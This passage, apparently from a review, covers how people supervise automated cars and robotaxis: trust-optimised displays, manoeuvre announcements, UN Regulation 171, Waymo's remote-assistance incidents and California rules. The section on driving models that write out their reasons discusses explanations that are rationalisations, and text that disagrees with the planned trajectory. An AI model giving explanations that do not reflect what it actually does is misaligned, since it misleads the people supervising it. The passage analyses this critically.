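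The 2026 study by Colley and colleagues adjusted the display to each person's ratings. An optimisation program controlled 16 settings, including whether to show the car's own path and how transparent to make it. On the first day, participants in the optimised groups took 10 or 15 simulated rides of 33 seconds and rated the display after each one. The program then proposed new settings that it predicted they would rate higher for trust, perceived safety, predictability, usefulness and looks, and lower for workload. Other participants got a design averaged from those of eight experts, made their own or saw no display. On the second and third days, the program kept adjusting the display for some people and left it unchanged for others.

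Of the 74 participants, those whose displays were continually adjusted reported less workload each day, from 7.3 out of 20 on the first day to 4.4 on the third. Their trust rose from 4.3 to 4.7 out of 5. They trusted the car significantly more than the group with fixed displays did, but the gap did not grow significantly over the three days, so it isn't clear that the continued adjustments caused it.

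A bigger problem with using trust as a target is that the program searched for settings that made people trust the car more, regardless of how reliable it was. If hiding a flickering overlay raised someone's ratings, the program would learn to hide it, even if the flicker accurately indicated that the software was performing poorly. The researchers acknowledge that they collected only subjective ratings and that changes to the display could affect how people monitor the car.

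### What the ratings leave out

Several of these papers present their displays as a way to calibrate trust, but none tested whether they do. According to the 2023 paper, a test would need to measure the car's ability and compare cars of different ability. Suppose that without a display, people rate their trust in a good car and a poor one at 3.5 out of 5. If a display raises both scores to 3.8, it has only made people more trusting. If it moves the good car to 3.8 and the poor one to 2.5, it has helped people tell the two apart. Each Colley study tested only one level of ability, so a rise or fall in trust could have been an improvement or a mistake.

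The studies provide even less evidence about whether a driver would catch a bad plan. Participants watched videos or simulated rides at home and couldn't brake. The researchers didn't insert wrong paths and count who noticed, and Jansen and colleagues, whose overlays contained plenty of real errors, didn't record how many each person saw. The situation awareness ratings don't show this either, because participants judged their own understanding in a questionnaire. Someone who has missed a cyclist doesn't know it and may rate her understanding highly.

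Helldin's and Beller's studies measured takeovers, but their displays showed how well the automation was working, not where the car was going. Drivers took over earlier when they saw a warning symbol, which is a reason to tell them when the system is working poorly. These results don't show that a driver who sees a blue path line will notice when it leads the wrong way.

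## Announcing and explaining driving manoeuvres in advance

A path line on a screen shows where a car will go but not why, and only to someone who is looking at the screen. A spoken message such as "slow lorry ahead, moving left" can give both the action and the reason to a driver whose eyes are on the road. Designers must decide whether to give the action, the reason or both, how early to give the message, and whether to use voice, sound, light, vibration or text.

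A car can announce a manoeuvre by voice, chime or text, and the choice limits how much it can explain and how quickly. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so a voice needs four seconds to say "changing to the left lane to pass a slow lorry". A car at 100 kilometres an hour covers 111 metres in that time. A chime takes a fraction of a second, but the driver has to remember what it means. Text can stay on the screen until the driver has time for it, but reading it means looking away from the road.

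### Actions and reasons

Koo and colleagues compared announcements of actions and reasons in *Why did my car just do that?* (2015). Sixty-four people drove a simulated car that sometimes braked by itself. Just before it did, some heard what the car was doing ("The car is braking"), some heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), some heard both and some heard nothing. Drivers liked hearing only the reason best and drove better with it. They drove poorly when they heard only the action, perhaps because they would have felt the braking a moment later and the message gave no hint about where to look. Those who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings.

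Drivers did not prefer the combined message, even though it made them safest, so a manufacturer that chose its announcements by asking customers would probably have dropped it. The result may not apply to driverless taxis. Koo's drivers still had to steer, so they could act immediately on a warning about an obstacle, which a passenger can't do.

In *Investigating drivers' trust in autonomous vehicles' decisions of lane changing events*, Ayoub and Zhou studied how much detail people want in explanations of lane changes. They trained a program on recorded traffic to predict lane changes, and used a second program to find which facts had influenced each prediction, such as the distance to the next car in the left lane. In an online survey, people saw between three and seven of these facts about each lane change, both as a table of numbers and as a picture. They recruited 250 people and kept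 the answers of 190, excluding those who had finished suspiciously fast.

Pictures were easier to understand than tables. With five facts, people rated the mental effort at 3.42 out of 7 for pictures and 4.22 for tables. The number of facts had a less consistent effect. Trust in decisions shown as pictures was 4.74 with three facts, 3.97 with five and 4.72 with six. A different group of only about 40 people saw each number of facts, so the dip at five may reflect differences between the groups.

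Perceived risk followed a clearer pattern, rising steadily in the picture version from 3.68 with three facts to 5.00 with seven. The researchers made the shorter versions by deleting facts from the longest one, so people who saw more of the traffic judged the same lane changes to be riskier. With tables, trust and perceived risk were both higher at seven facts than at three, although Ayoub and Zhou suggest that the two move in opposite directions. They recommend pictures with four, five or six facts, largely because people said they preferred those amounts, but trust was lowest at five in both formats.

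The survey collected only ratings, so it does not show whether extra facts help people to recognise a bad lane change. Participants could also study each picture at their own pace, whereas a driver at motorway speed has only a few seconds and needs some of that time to check the mirror.

### Before, after or not at all

Du and colleagues tested the timing of explanations in *Look who's talking now* (2019). Thirty-two people rode in a simulated automated car under four conditions: the car gave no explanation, explained its actions beforehand, explained them afterwards, or explained its plan and let the person approve or refuse it. People trusted and preferred the car more when it explained its actions beforehand, but their anxiety and mental workload did not differ.

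Supervisors have a more basic reason to want the explanation before the manoeuvre, since one given afterwards can't help them stop a mistake. But Du's team measured attitudes to the car, which don't show whether people would reject a bad plan.

In *When2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) questioned whether a car should announce every event. Forty-one people wearing virtual-reality headsets rode in a driverless car, sometimes watching the road and sometimes using a phone. In half of the rides, a recorded voice explained each event as it began, for example when the car gave way to a pedestrian. In the other half, the voice spoke immediately, waited 20 seconds or stayed silent, depending on how important the event was and what the passenger was doing. Passengers found the selective voice more appropriate and much less disruptive, but they didn't trust it any more or less. The researchers chose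 the timing for each of the six situations in advance, so the study tested their judgement about when to speak. In a real car, software would have to make that judgement.

An automated car can reasonably stay silent when its passenger is already watching a pedestrian cross, and it can often wait 20 seconds before reporting a blocked drop-off point. But it has to tell a level 2 driver about a lane change before the manoeuvre begins, and the more absorbed she is in something else, the more the announcement needs to interrupt her.

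### UN Regulation 171

In Europe, some of these design choices are legal requirements. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers level 2 systems, under the name driver control assistance systems. It comes from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which sets vehicle standards that apply in the EU, the UK and Japan, among other places. The United States does not use this regulation.

The regulation distinguishes three kinds of manoeuvre. In a driver-initiated manoeuvre, the driver tells the car what to do without any prompting. In a driver-confirmed manoeuvre, the car proposes a manoeuvre and waits for the driver to approve it. In a system-initiated manoeuvre, the car gives the driver enough notice to react and then goes ahead unless the driver objects.

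When the car asks the driver to confirm a manoeuvre, it must show a specific visual signal and give her enough time to answer. If she doesn't answer, it must not begin the manoeuvre. Even if she agrees, it may begin only if the way is still clear and the reason for the manoeuvre still exists. For manoeuvres that the car starts itself, the regulation requires at least three seconds' notice "where possible".

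The car must have a justifiable reason for any manoeuvre it proposes, but it only has to announce the manoeuvre to the driver, not explain it. Koo's experiment suggests that the explanation is more useful than the announcement.

Showing a message also conflicts somewhat with keeping the driver's eyes on the road. The car must show proposals visually, but under the regulation the dashboard does not count as a place where drivers need to look. If a driver looks at it for five seconds, the car must prompt her to look back at the road. Five seconds is long enough to read a short message, but probably not to read a table of seven facts and then glance in the mirror.

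UNECE acknowledges in the regulation's introduction that drivers tend to supervise less as a system gets better. The regulation therefore requires cars to monitor the driver's hands and eyes, and forbids them to start a manoeuvre while warning the driver to pay attention. But UNECE concedes that monitoring can't directly detect when a driver is looking at the road but thinking about something else. A driver who looks up can count as visually engaged again after as little as a fifth of a second, depending on the situation. In that time she could notice brake lights but would struggle to judge a gap in traffic.

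### One lane change under three arrangements

A car is travelling at 100 kilometres an hour on a motorway and catching up with a lorry doing 80. In the lane to the left, another car is approaching from behind at 130. If lane changes are driver-initiated, the driver notices the lorry, checks her mirror and tells her car to move over. Her car then checks the gap and changes lanes. She doesn't need an announcement because she requested the manoeuvre, but she still has to watch in case her car misjudges the gap.

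If lane changes need the driver's confirmation, her car detects that the lorry is slow and proposes to overtake. The driver checks her mirror and agrees, though she may agree without looking if that has become a habit. The faster car behind her comes 8.3 metres closer for every second she takes to answer, so a gap that was large enough when the proposal appeared may be too small when she agrees. Her car therefore has to check the gap again before changing lanes. If she misses the message, she stays behind the lorry and loses a little time.

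When the system initiates lane changes, the car announces that it will overtake and does so unless the driver stops it. The driver may have only three seconds to notice the message, check the mirror, judge the gap and object. A driver who misses the message can still steer or brake once the manoeuvre is under way, and the regulation limits the force needed to override the steering to 50 newtons, about the weight of a five-kilogram bag.

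The regulation also limits how hard the car may make the approaching driver brake. After a short delay, braking at 3 m/s² must be enough to keep the approaching car at least one second's travel behind. The smallest acceptable gap when the overtaking car's tyre crosses the line is therefore

gap = (u − v)·A + (u − v)²/(2 × 3) + v × 1

where u is the approaching car's speed and v the overtaking car's, both in metres a second, and A is the delay. A is 0.4 seconds if the overtaking car has had the other car's full width in view for at least a second while drifting towards the line, and 1.4 seconds otherwise. With the shorter delay, the gap here is 3.3 + 11.6 + 27.8, or about 43 metres. With the longer one, it is 51 metres.

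The car changing lanes normally has to indicate for three seconds before it crosses the line, and the faster car behind gains 25 metres in that time. The faster car therefore needs to be at least 68 metres back when the indicator comes on, even with the shorter delay. The car changing lanes can calculate this distance instantly, but its driver has to judge it by eye in a mirror.

If the sensors detect nothing behind, the software must assume that a vehicle is approaching from the edge of their range, travelling at the speed limit or 130 kilometres an hour, whichever is lower. This assumption protects a vehicle too far back for the sensors to pick up, but not a motorcyclist 30 metres back whom they have missed.

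### Letting the car start the manoeuvre

The original version of Regulation 171 mentioned system-initiated manoeuvres but left most of their requirements blank. A later supplement removed these mentions to prevent misunderstandings, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations.

The 01 series of amendments added the missing requirements. Under UNECE's *Proposal for the new 01 series of amendments* (2024), the driver must have time to reject an announced manoeuvre. Whether the car may start the manoeuvre also depends on where she is looking, and after asking her to look at the road, it must wait at least seven seconds. The car may initiate manoeuvres only on highways, which UNECE defines as roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The United Nations (2025) announced that the proposal, with some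 changes, had become binding on 26 September 2025. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, noted in *UN working party cautious on driving features* (2025) that the driver must also have her hands on the wheel for a lane change that the car initiates.

The seven-second wait presumably gives a driver who has just looked up time to work out what is happening around her. The gaze condition addresses the risk that she misses the announcement. Under the original rules, a driver can look away for almost five seconds before the car has to warn her, so she could miss a silent three-second announcement entirely. A proposed supplement to the 01 series, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, sets a stricter limit of two seconds of disengagement for starting a manoeuvre. UNECE's working party on automated vehicles adopted the supplement in May 2026 and sent it on for a vote in November.

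A delay in the display can also shorten the driver's notice, for example from three seconds to two and a half if a message appears half a second late. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), France proposed in May 2026 that manufacturers document the time between the software starting an intervention and the screen showing it, so that testers who rely on the screen can correct their measurements.

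The 02 series of amendments goes further by allowing cars to start manoeuvres on roads other than highways, and when the driver doesn't have to hold the wheel. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) explains that a car could overtake without confirmation on motorways in hands-off mode, or on any road, including city streets, if the driver keeps her hands on the wheel. A UN committee adopted the 02 series in June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*). The 01 series came into force a little over six months after its vote, so on the same timetable the 02 series would apply from about January 2027.

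At a meeting in January 2026, China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026). Norway's representative raised a similar question and worried that the new rules might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. The chair of the group that drafted the amendments replied that each series added new uses and was not meant to correct safety problems. This didn't answer China's question, and there can have been little experience of the 01 series on the road because it had been in force for less than four months.

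National regulators can also approve systems that the UN rules don't yet cover. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, lists approvals for hands-off motorway driving in Fords, a BMW system that combines hands-off motorway driving with automated lane changes, and Tesla's driver assistance. In *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), ETSC objected that some of Tesla's functions appear to go beyond even the 02 series. In its *Q&A* (2026), ETSC expects EU member states to vote on Tesla's system soon, possibly on 15 December. RDW stresses that the European version is not comparable to the American one, so Tesla's US manual is not a reliable guide to how lane changes will work in Europe.

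### Driving models that write out their reasons

A driving model that writes out its reasoning could supply the "why" of an announcement automatically, but the text might sound plausible and have little to do with the path. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes introspective explanations, which reflect what the driving software responded to, from rationalisations, which are reasonable stories based on what the software did. To get introspective explanations, Kim and colleagues trained the network that wrote the text to focus on the same parts of the image as the network that controlled the car.

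NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* model outputs a chain of reasoning along with its trajectory, and researchers checked whether the two agreed. A program extracts the intended action from the text, such as braking or steering left, and compares it with the trajectory. During one stage of training, the model earned a reward when the speed and direction both matched. NVIDIA reports that this stage improved agreement by 37 per cent. Since agreement can't exceed 100 per cent, the text and the trajectory must have disagreed in at least 27 per cent of cases beforehand. An announcement that contradicts the manoeuvre, such as "slowing for the lorry" just before the car pulls out to overtake, is worse for the driver than no announcement.

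Even perfect agreement would only show that the text describes the right action. "Slowing for a cyclist" matches any path on which the car slows down, whether or not there is a cyclist. NVIDIA's researchers therefore also used another AI model to grade the quality of the reasoning, and report that training improved it by 45 per cent. The explanations are then better on average, but a driver can't tell whether a particular explanation is correct from how fluent it is.

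*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) tested whether the path depends on the written reasoning. The researchers trained driving models to write their reasoning before producing a trajectory, then compared the effects of removing different kinds of information. Removing the reasoning hardly changed the planning scores, while removing information about the car's own motion and its route lowered them sharply. The researchers concluded that the reasoning was probably a by-product of training and did not determine the plan.

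NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* reports more encouraging results, with planning up to 12 per cent more accurate on difficult cases than that of a version that produced only trajectories. But training on written reasons could have improved the model's driving even if its plans don't depend on the reason it writes on a given trip. A more direct test would be to edit that reason, for instance by changing a slow lorry to a fast one, and see whether the car still plans to overtake.

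## Remote assistants who approve or suggest paths for driverless cars

A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to override a bad plan, so when its software cannot confidently choose what to do, it may send a question or a plan to a remote assistant, who could be in another state or on another continent. Much of the public information about this work comes from letters that seven American companies sent to Senator Edward Markey in early 2026. The rest comes largely from two Waymo incidents: an illegal pass of a school bus in Austin and a traffic jam during a power cut in San Francisco.

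### One request, step by step

The car behind the delivery truck first has to recognise that it needs help. It stops, or keeps driving cautiously, and sends a request. At Waymo, software assigns the request to any free assistant trained to handle that type. The assistants work from a general pool, so the one who answers has probably not been following this car and has to work out what is happening on the street.

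Companies differ in what they show their assistants. Motional's agents see data from the car's exterior cameras and sensors, along with its proposed plan. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that its tool shows assistants what the car sees and hears, and what it plans to do. An assistant who sees both the camera picture and the plan can check one against the other.

Waymo says the average time from a car's request to the assistant's answer is "a matter of seconds", of which transmission typically takes less than half a second. The rest is spent assigning the request to an assistant, who then looks at the scene, thinks, and types or clicks an answer. The street may have changed by then, so the car checks the answer against its latest sensor data before moving.

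Waymo sent Markey a video of this check. An assistant had suggested a route, but the car waited because it had detected a cyclist about to enter that route. Once the road was clear, the car reversed to make room, the assistant proposed rejoining the road, and the car did so.

Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before a remote assistant replies. But Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, that a car requesting confirmation at a dark traffic signal waits until someone responds. Waymo's remote assistance is therefore sometimes optional advice and sometimes required approval, and a shortage of assistants matters far more when approval is required.

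### Answering, approving and drawing

Remote assistants may answer a factual question, approve the car's plan or draw a new path. The car can check each kind of input, but the checks catch different mistakes.

| The assistant's task | A mistake the car should catch | A mistake it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a factual question | An answer that contradicts clear sensor data | A wrong answer about the very thing the car was unsure of |
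| Approve the car's plan | Approval of a path that something has since entered | Approval of a path through an object missing from the world model |
| Draw a new path | A path through an obstacle the car has detected | A path that is physically clear but illegal |

A factual question is the quickest to answer, but the assistant may not see what the car will do with the answer. Approving a plan lets the assistant see what the car will do, but it also encourages a quick yes, for reasons discussed later under routine approval. Drawing a path takes the most work, but it provides an independent judgment, because the assistant has to decide where the car should go before seeing whether the software's choice matches.

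The car asks for help in the situations it is least able to judge, which limits its ability to check the reply. If it can't tell whether a row of cones closes the road, it can't reliably tell whether the assistant has interpreted the cones correctly, though it can still reject a path that would hit one.

### What the companies allow

The companies' letters describe quite different powers for remote assistants. The delays in the table come from the letters and from follow-up correspondence in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on his investigation. They are one-way transmission times in milliseconds and don't include the time a person needs to answer.

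| Company | What assistants can do | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice to trucks | Not given |
| May Mobility | Approve the car's proposed choices or suggest others | 100–140; 500 at worst |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | 300 from the car, 80 to it |
| Nuro | Give "limited, structured input" | 200 |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, drive the car slowly | Not given |
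| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest paths | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | 333 at worst |

May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, comes closest to a pure approval system. Its assistants approve or suggest choices that may take the vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". Such a manoeuvre needs the assistant's agreement, but the software can still reject, adjust or delay it. Motional's arrangement is similar.

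Aurora, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox also told Markey that their vehicles can reject an assistant's advice. Waymo says it tests every software release to check that its cars reject unsafe path suggestions. It has also built a tool that lets a specially trained assistant prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but by February 2026 nobody had used it outside training.

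Tesla gives its assistants the most control. They can nudge a car forwards or backwards a short distance and, as a last resort, drive it themselves. They can begin only when the car is stationary, and the car limits them to 10 miles an hour. Tesla says this lets them move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it.

Delay is a bigger problem for remote driving than for approval. Markey's office cites 2019 research by Neumeier and colleagues suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At Tesla's speed limit, a car covers 1.3 metres in that time. A remote driver has to correct the steering continuously using slightly delayed pictures, whereas an assistant who approves a plan leaves the steering to the car.

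Markey's office says that no research or federal standard has established how much delay is too much for remote assistance. Zoox argues that outdated images do little harm because its car would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality. That is reasonable if the car can see, for example, a cyclist who has moved into its path, but less reassuring if the assistant has answered a question that the car couldn't settle itself.

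### Training, scoring and missing numbers

Motional trains its agents for about 60 days, and Waymo certifies its assistants separately for each type of request and retests them every six months. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility gives its assistants a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Waymo is the only one of the seven with assistants overseas. About half of its assistants are in the Philippines, and its US staff handle the more complex cases, such as collisions.

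Waymo scores its assistants on correctness and handling time. These goals can conflict, since checking one more camera view may prevent a mistake but takes longer. But a Waymo assistant who makes a mistake immediately loses certification and must retrain. Motional evaluates agents on measures that include how many requests they complete successfully and how long they take. If "successfully" only means that the car got moving again, a quick approval of a bad plan could count as a success.

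May Mobility regularly searches its records for sessions that an assistant could have handled better. It turns those cases into training simulations and counsels the assistant, and it can dismiss assistants who keep making serious errors. Tesla audits randomly chosen requests to see whether the assistant took the right action. Random audits can catch bad approvals that incident investigations would miss, because most bad approvals probably don't cause a crash.

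None of the letters includes an error rate, but the companies already have much of what they would need to measure one. For example, Waymo trains people on recordings of real events, so it could replay cases with known answers and count how often certified assistants get them wrong. To test approval specifically, it would have to include some bad plans.

All seven companies also refused to disclose how often their vehicles use remote assistance. Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is little guide to how its software performs, partly because its cars resolve most of them unaided. But the number of answers that cars act on would help outsiders estimate how often they act on wrong ones. Waymo's cars drive about four million miles a week. If they acted on one answer every 100 miles and one answer in 1,000 was wrong, they would act on 40 wrong answers a week. If they acted on one answer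 every 10,000 miles, they would act on a wrong one about every two and a half weeks. Both request rates are hypothetical, and outsiders can't tell which is closer to the real one.

Motional reported that about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 helped cars around unusual stationary obstacles, and that this share has since fallen to about 6 per cent as the cars have got better at changing lanes. This is good evidence that the planner improved at one task, but it doesn't show that remote interactions have become less frequent overall, since their total number could have risen while the share fell. Most requests now involve other situations, so an assistant's record with stationary obstacles may not predict how well she will handle them.

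Motional also trains its software on path plans that people have reviewed. Good corrections can then help the whole fleet, but a bad plan that an assistant approved could train the software to plan badly unless someone removes it from the data.

### The school bus in Austin

The clearest public example of a wrong answer is in a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, at about 7.55 a.m. on 12 January 2026.

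A school bus heading west had stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop for these signals on an undivided road like this one. An empty Waymo car heading east was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.

The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went past, heading east, before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then set off and passed the bus while its stop arms were still out, and a car behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody crashed.

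Two safeguards failed in this case. The assistant was asked to settle a fact about the scene and gave the wrong answer, and the car's ability to reject bad advice did not stop it from acting on that answer. The assistant was not reviewing a path, so the case does not show whether people spot mistakes in a plan preview.

A collision check might not have helped, because the bus was on the other side of the road and the lane ahead may have been physically clear. The only reason to stay stopped was the law about school buses, and the assistant's answer removed that reason. In Waymo's cyclist video, the car rejected a path because it detected something in the way, which is a much easier test.

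A car can treat an answer as a ruling or as evidence to weigh against its own observations. Suppose its software puts the chance that the signals are on at 90 per cent, and assistants get this question wrong 2 per cent of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are on is still

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 0.16

or 16 per cent, which is far too high to drive past children. A second "No" from someone who had looked independently would bring it down to about 0.4 per cent. If the car had started at 50 per cent, a single "No" would leave a 2 per cent chance. These figures are invented, and the NTSB has not yet explained how Waymo's software used the answer. But they show why a car that has already stopped for a bus should need more than one word to change its mind.

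The two possible mistakes also differed greatly in severity. A wrong "Yes" would have delayed an empty car until the bus moved off. A prompt that included the consequence, such as "If you answer no, the car will pass the bus", might have made an assistant look again. It would also have made the factual question more like a request to approve a plan.

Markey's office asked whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered old pictures, but neither looks like a good explanation. The assistant was in Michigan, not the Philippines, and Waymo requires all its assistants to hold a driving licence. The stop arms were out when the car stopped and still out when it passed, so pictures a fraction of a second old should have shown them too. Markey's office also asked why the car followed the advice, which is a better question.

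Waymo had already recalled its software over school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes cars that stopped for a bus and then set off before it had turned off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. Waymo finished installing the fix by mid-November 2025, two months before the wrong "No". In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate in 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents under review happened after the fix, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The NTSB's account doesn't establish how many of the other incidents involved an assistant.

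### The power cut in San Francisco

An assistant gave a wrong answer in Austin, but the problem in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 was that answers came too slowly. During a power cut that affected nearly a third of the city, Waymo's cars asked an assistant to confirm that it was safe to go at some dark traffic signals. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these confirmations "out of an abundance of caution" when its service was new.

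Some traffic signals went dark as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for hours. Requests to remote assistants began to back up at about 5 p.m., and cars waiting at junctions for a reply added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m.

Waymo told the Commission that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. That total includes stops caused by traffic and other drivers as well as by dark signals. In more than 96 per cent of cases the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo knows of two cars that emergency workers moved.

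A simple model shows how a queue like this can appear suddenly. Suppose 70 assistants are on duty, as Waymo reported for its whole fleet two months later, and each request takes 10 seconds. They can answer

70 × 60 / 10 = 420 requests a minute.

If 400 requests a minute arrive at random, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about two seconds. At 500 a minute, the queue grows by 80 every minute. After ten minutes 800 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait almost two minutes more. So a large team can seem to be coping at 95 per cent of its capacity, but fall badly behind soon after requests exceed that capacity. In practice the queue would grow more slowly, because a waiting car doesn't send new requests.

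The model is too optimistic for that night. Even if all of the day's roughly 7,000 crossings of dark signals had needed an answer and had happened within one hour, assistants would have received 117 requests a minute, well below the modeled capacity of 420. So requests took much longer than 10 seconds, or far fewer than 70 assistants were free and qualified to answer them, or cars sent many requests that didn't lead to a crossing. With 35 assistants and one minute per request, capacity would fall to 35 a minute, and a surge of 117 would far exceed it.

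More careful checking reduces the number of requests a team can handle. If assistants took 15 seconds per request instead of 10, the team of 70 could answer only 280 requests a minute instead of 420. During a surge, managers could be tempted to ask for faster answers just when the streets are most confusing.

Companies can avoid this by reducing demand for assistance. Zoox says it monitors how busy its assistants are and will make fewer robotaxis available if necessary. Waymo has added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also now mark an area as blacked out, which gives cars there the reason for the dark signals, so they send fewer requests for help.

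Waymo's change removes a human check as well as a delay. Removing the check is sensible if assistants confirmed nearly every crossing, because it stopped few bad decisions. If they often told cars to wait, the change could make crossings riskier. Waymo's filing gives the number of long stops but not the share of requests that assistants refused.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The cars stopped and requested remote help, as their designers intended. But a rule that is cautious for one car can work badly when hundreds of cars follow it during the same power cut.

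Stanford CIS also pointed out that some of the robotaxis were blocking each other. An assistant may approve a car's plan to pull forward, but the car could remain stuck behind another whose request is further down the queue. Answering requests one by one would not necessarily clear the junction. Someone would need to see the whole group, which a preview of a single car's path doesn't show, and decide which car should move first.

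### Are the assistants driving?

The companies maintain that their assistants don't drive. Waymo says the car makes all the real-time decisions, including braking and swerving to avoid a collision, and that an assistant's input is only advice. It also cites its safety record, reporting 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse over its first 127 million driverless miles than human drivers had in the same areas.

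In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman rejects the distinction between advising and driving. He argues that a person who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving, and cites a reported Waymo mishap in which an assistant did this. Waymo had described the assistant's information as just "one additional input". Koopman replies that an accelerator pedal is also just one input to a modern car's computer. He suggests that a Waymo car asking for help could count as a level 2 system for a few tens of seconds, which would make the assistant its supervising driver.

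The Austin case supports much of this argument. The assistant never touched the controls, but the car was stationary when she answered "No" and then drove past the bus. Her answer influenced the manoeuvre as much as pressing the pedal would have. The comparison with level 2 is weaker, because an assistant who answers a question and returns to the pool may never find out what the car did next. Giving her a driver's responsibility without a driver's view and controls would be unfair and wouldn't make the car safer.

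Koopman also thinks the label matters less than whether the car and its assistants are safe together. Waymo's crash figures measure the combination, since assistants were helping throughout those miles. But they don't fully show whether it is safe, because illegally passing a school bus usually causes no crash. A company can have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers and still be worse than them at one dangerous task. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record on school buses is perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers.

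In that article, which he wrote before the NTSB described the wrong answer, Koopman also asks when a company should stop driving while it fixes a known fault. Austin's school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, and Waymo declined. Keeping the cars off the road at those times would have protected children from mistakes by both the software and the assistants.

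### Rules for remote assistants

Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance in the United States. An industry group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, publishes a voluntary best practice, and Waymo paid for an outside audit against it in 2025. Zoox, however, must meet training and reporting requirements for its assistants under the federal exemption that allows it to run its unusual vehicles.

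California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced new rules on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Some took effect immediately, and others were to follow over the next few months. The DMV defines a remote driver as someone who performs some or all of the driving in real time, such as steering or braking. A remote assistant provides information or advice, or gives the car a new goal. Under these definitions, someone who reports the colour of a traffic light is a remote assistant.

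A company must tell the California DMV how it assigns requests and how it decides how many assistants it needs. Each assistant must hold a valid driving licence and be certified for the type of request. The section on assistants doesn't specify a US licence, so it may not prevent Waymo from using staff in the Philippines. Assistants must also be able to bring a car to a controlled stop, though this helps only if they are watching when something goes wrong. The DMV applies the same requirements to commercial services as to test vehicles.

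To get a permit for driverless cars, a company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its vehicles are acceptably safe. The safety case must describe what assistants see, how that helps them understand the scene, and the average and maximum delay. It must also show that the company's operations can cope with that delay. The section on assistants sets no maximum delay and no minimum accuracy for assistants' answers.

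Since 1 July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when they see a driverless car apparently break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington. The company receives the notice whether the software or a remote assistant made the mistake.

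Companies must also report when a car becomes immobilised, but the DMV's definition covers a car only if it is stuck in a traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it away. A car that waits five minutes for an assistant and then continues on its own doesn't count. Of the 1,593 long stops during the San Francisco power cut, at most 63 could have met this definition.

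## Simulating Mars rover drives before sending the commands

A Mars rover can stay parked for days without getting in anyone's way, whereas a robotaxi that waits five minutes for an answer can block a street. The rover has to wait for commands because nobody on Earth can steer it in real time. At the average distance of 225 million kilometres, a radio signal takes 12.5 minutes each way. Perseverance, a car-sized rover that NASA landed in 2021, has a top speed of only 4.2 centimetres a second, but it could still drive 63 metres between photographing a hazard and receiving an order to stop.

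Planners therefore send at least a whole day's instructions at once. They usually get at most one chance to send commands per sol, a Martian day, about 40 minutes longer than Earth's (Verma, Hartman and colleagues, 2022, *First 210 solar days of Mars 2020 Perseverance Robotic Operations*). A mistake in those commands could end the mission. The Spirit rover, for example, drove into sand in 2009 and never got out. *The Best of Both Worlds*, by Maxwell, Cooper and colleagues, compares planning for Spirit and its twin, Opportunity, to writing hundreds of lines of low-level computer code every day. A single bug could cost up to $400 million, roughly the price of one rover.

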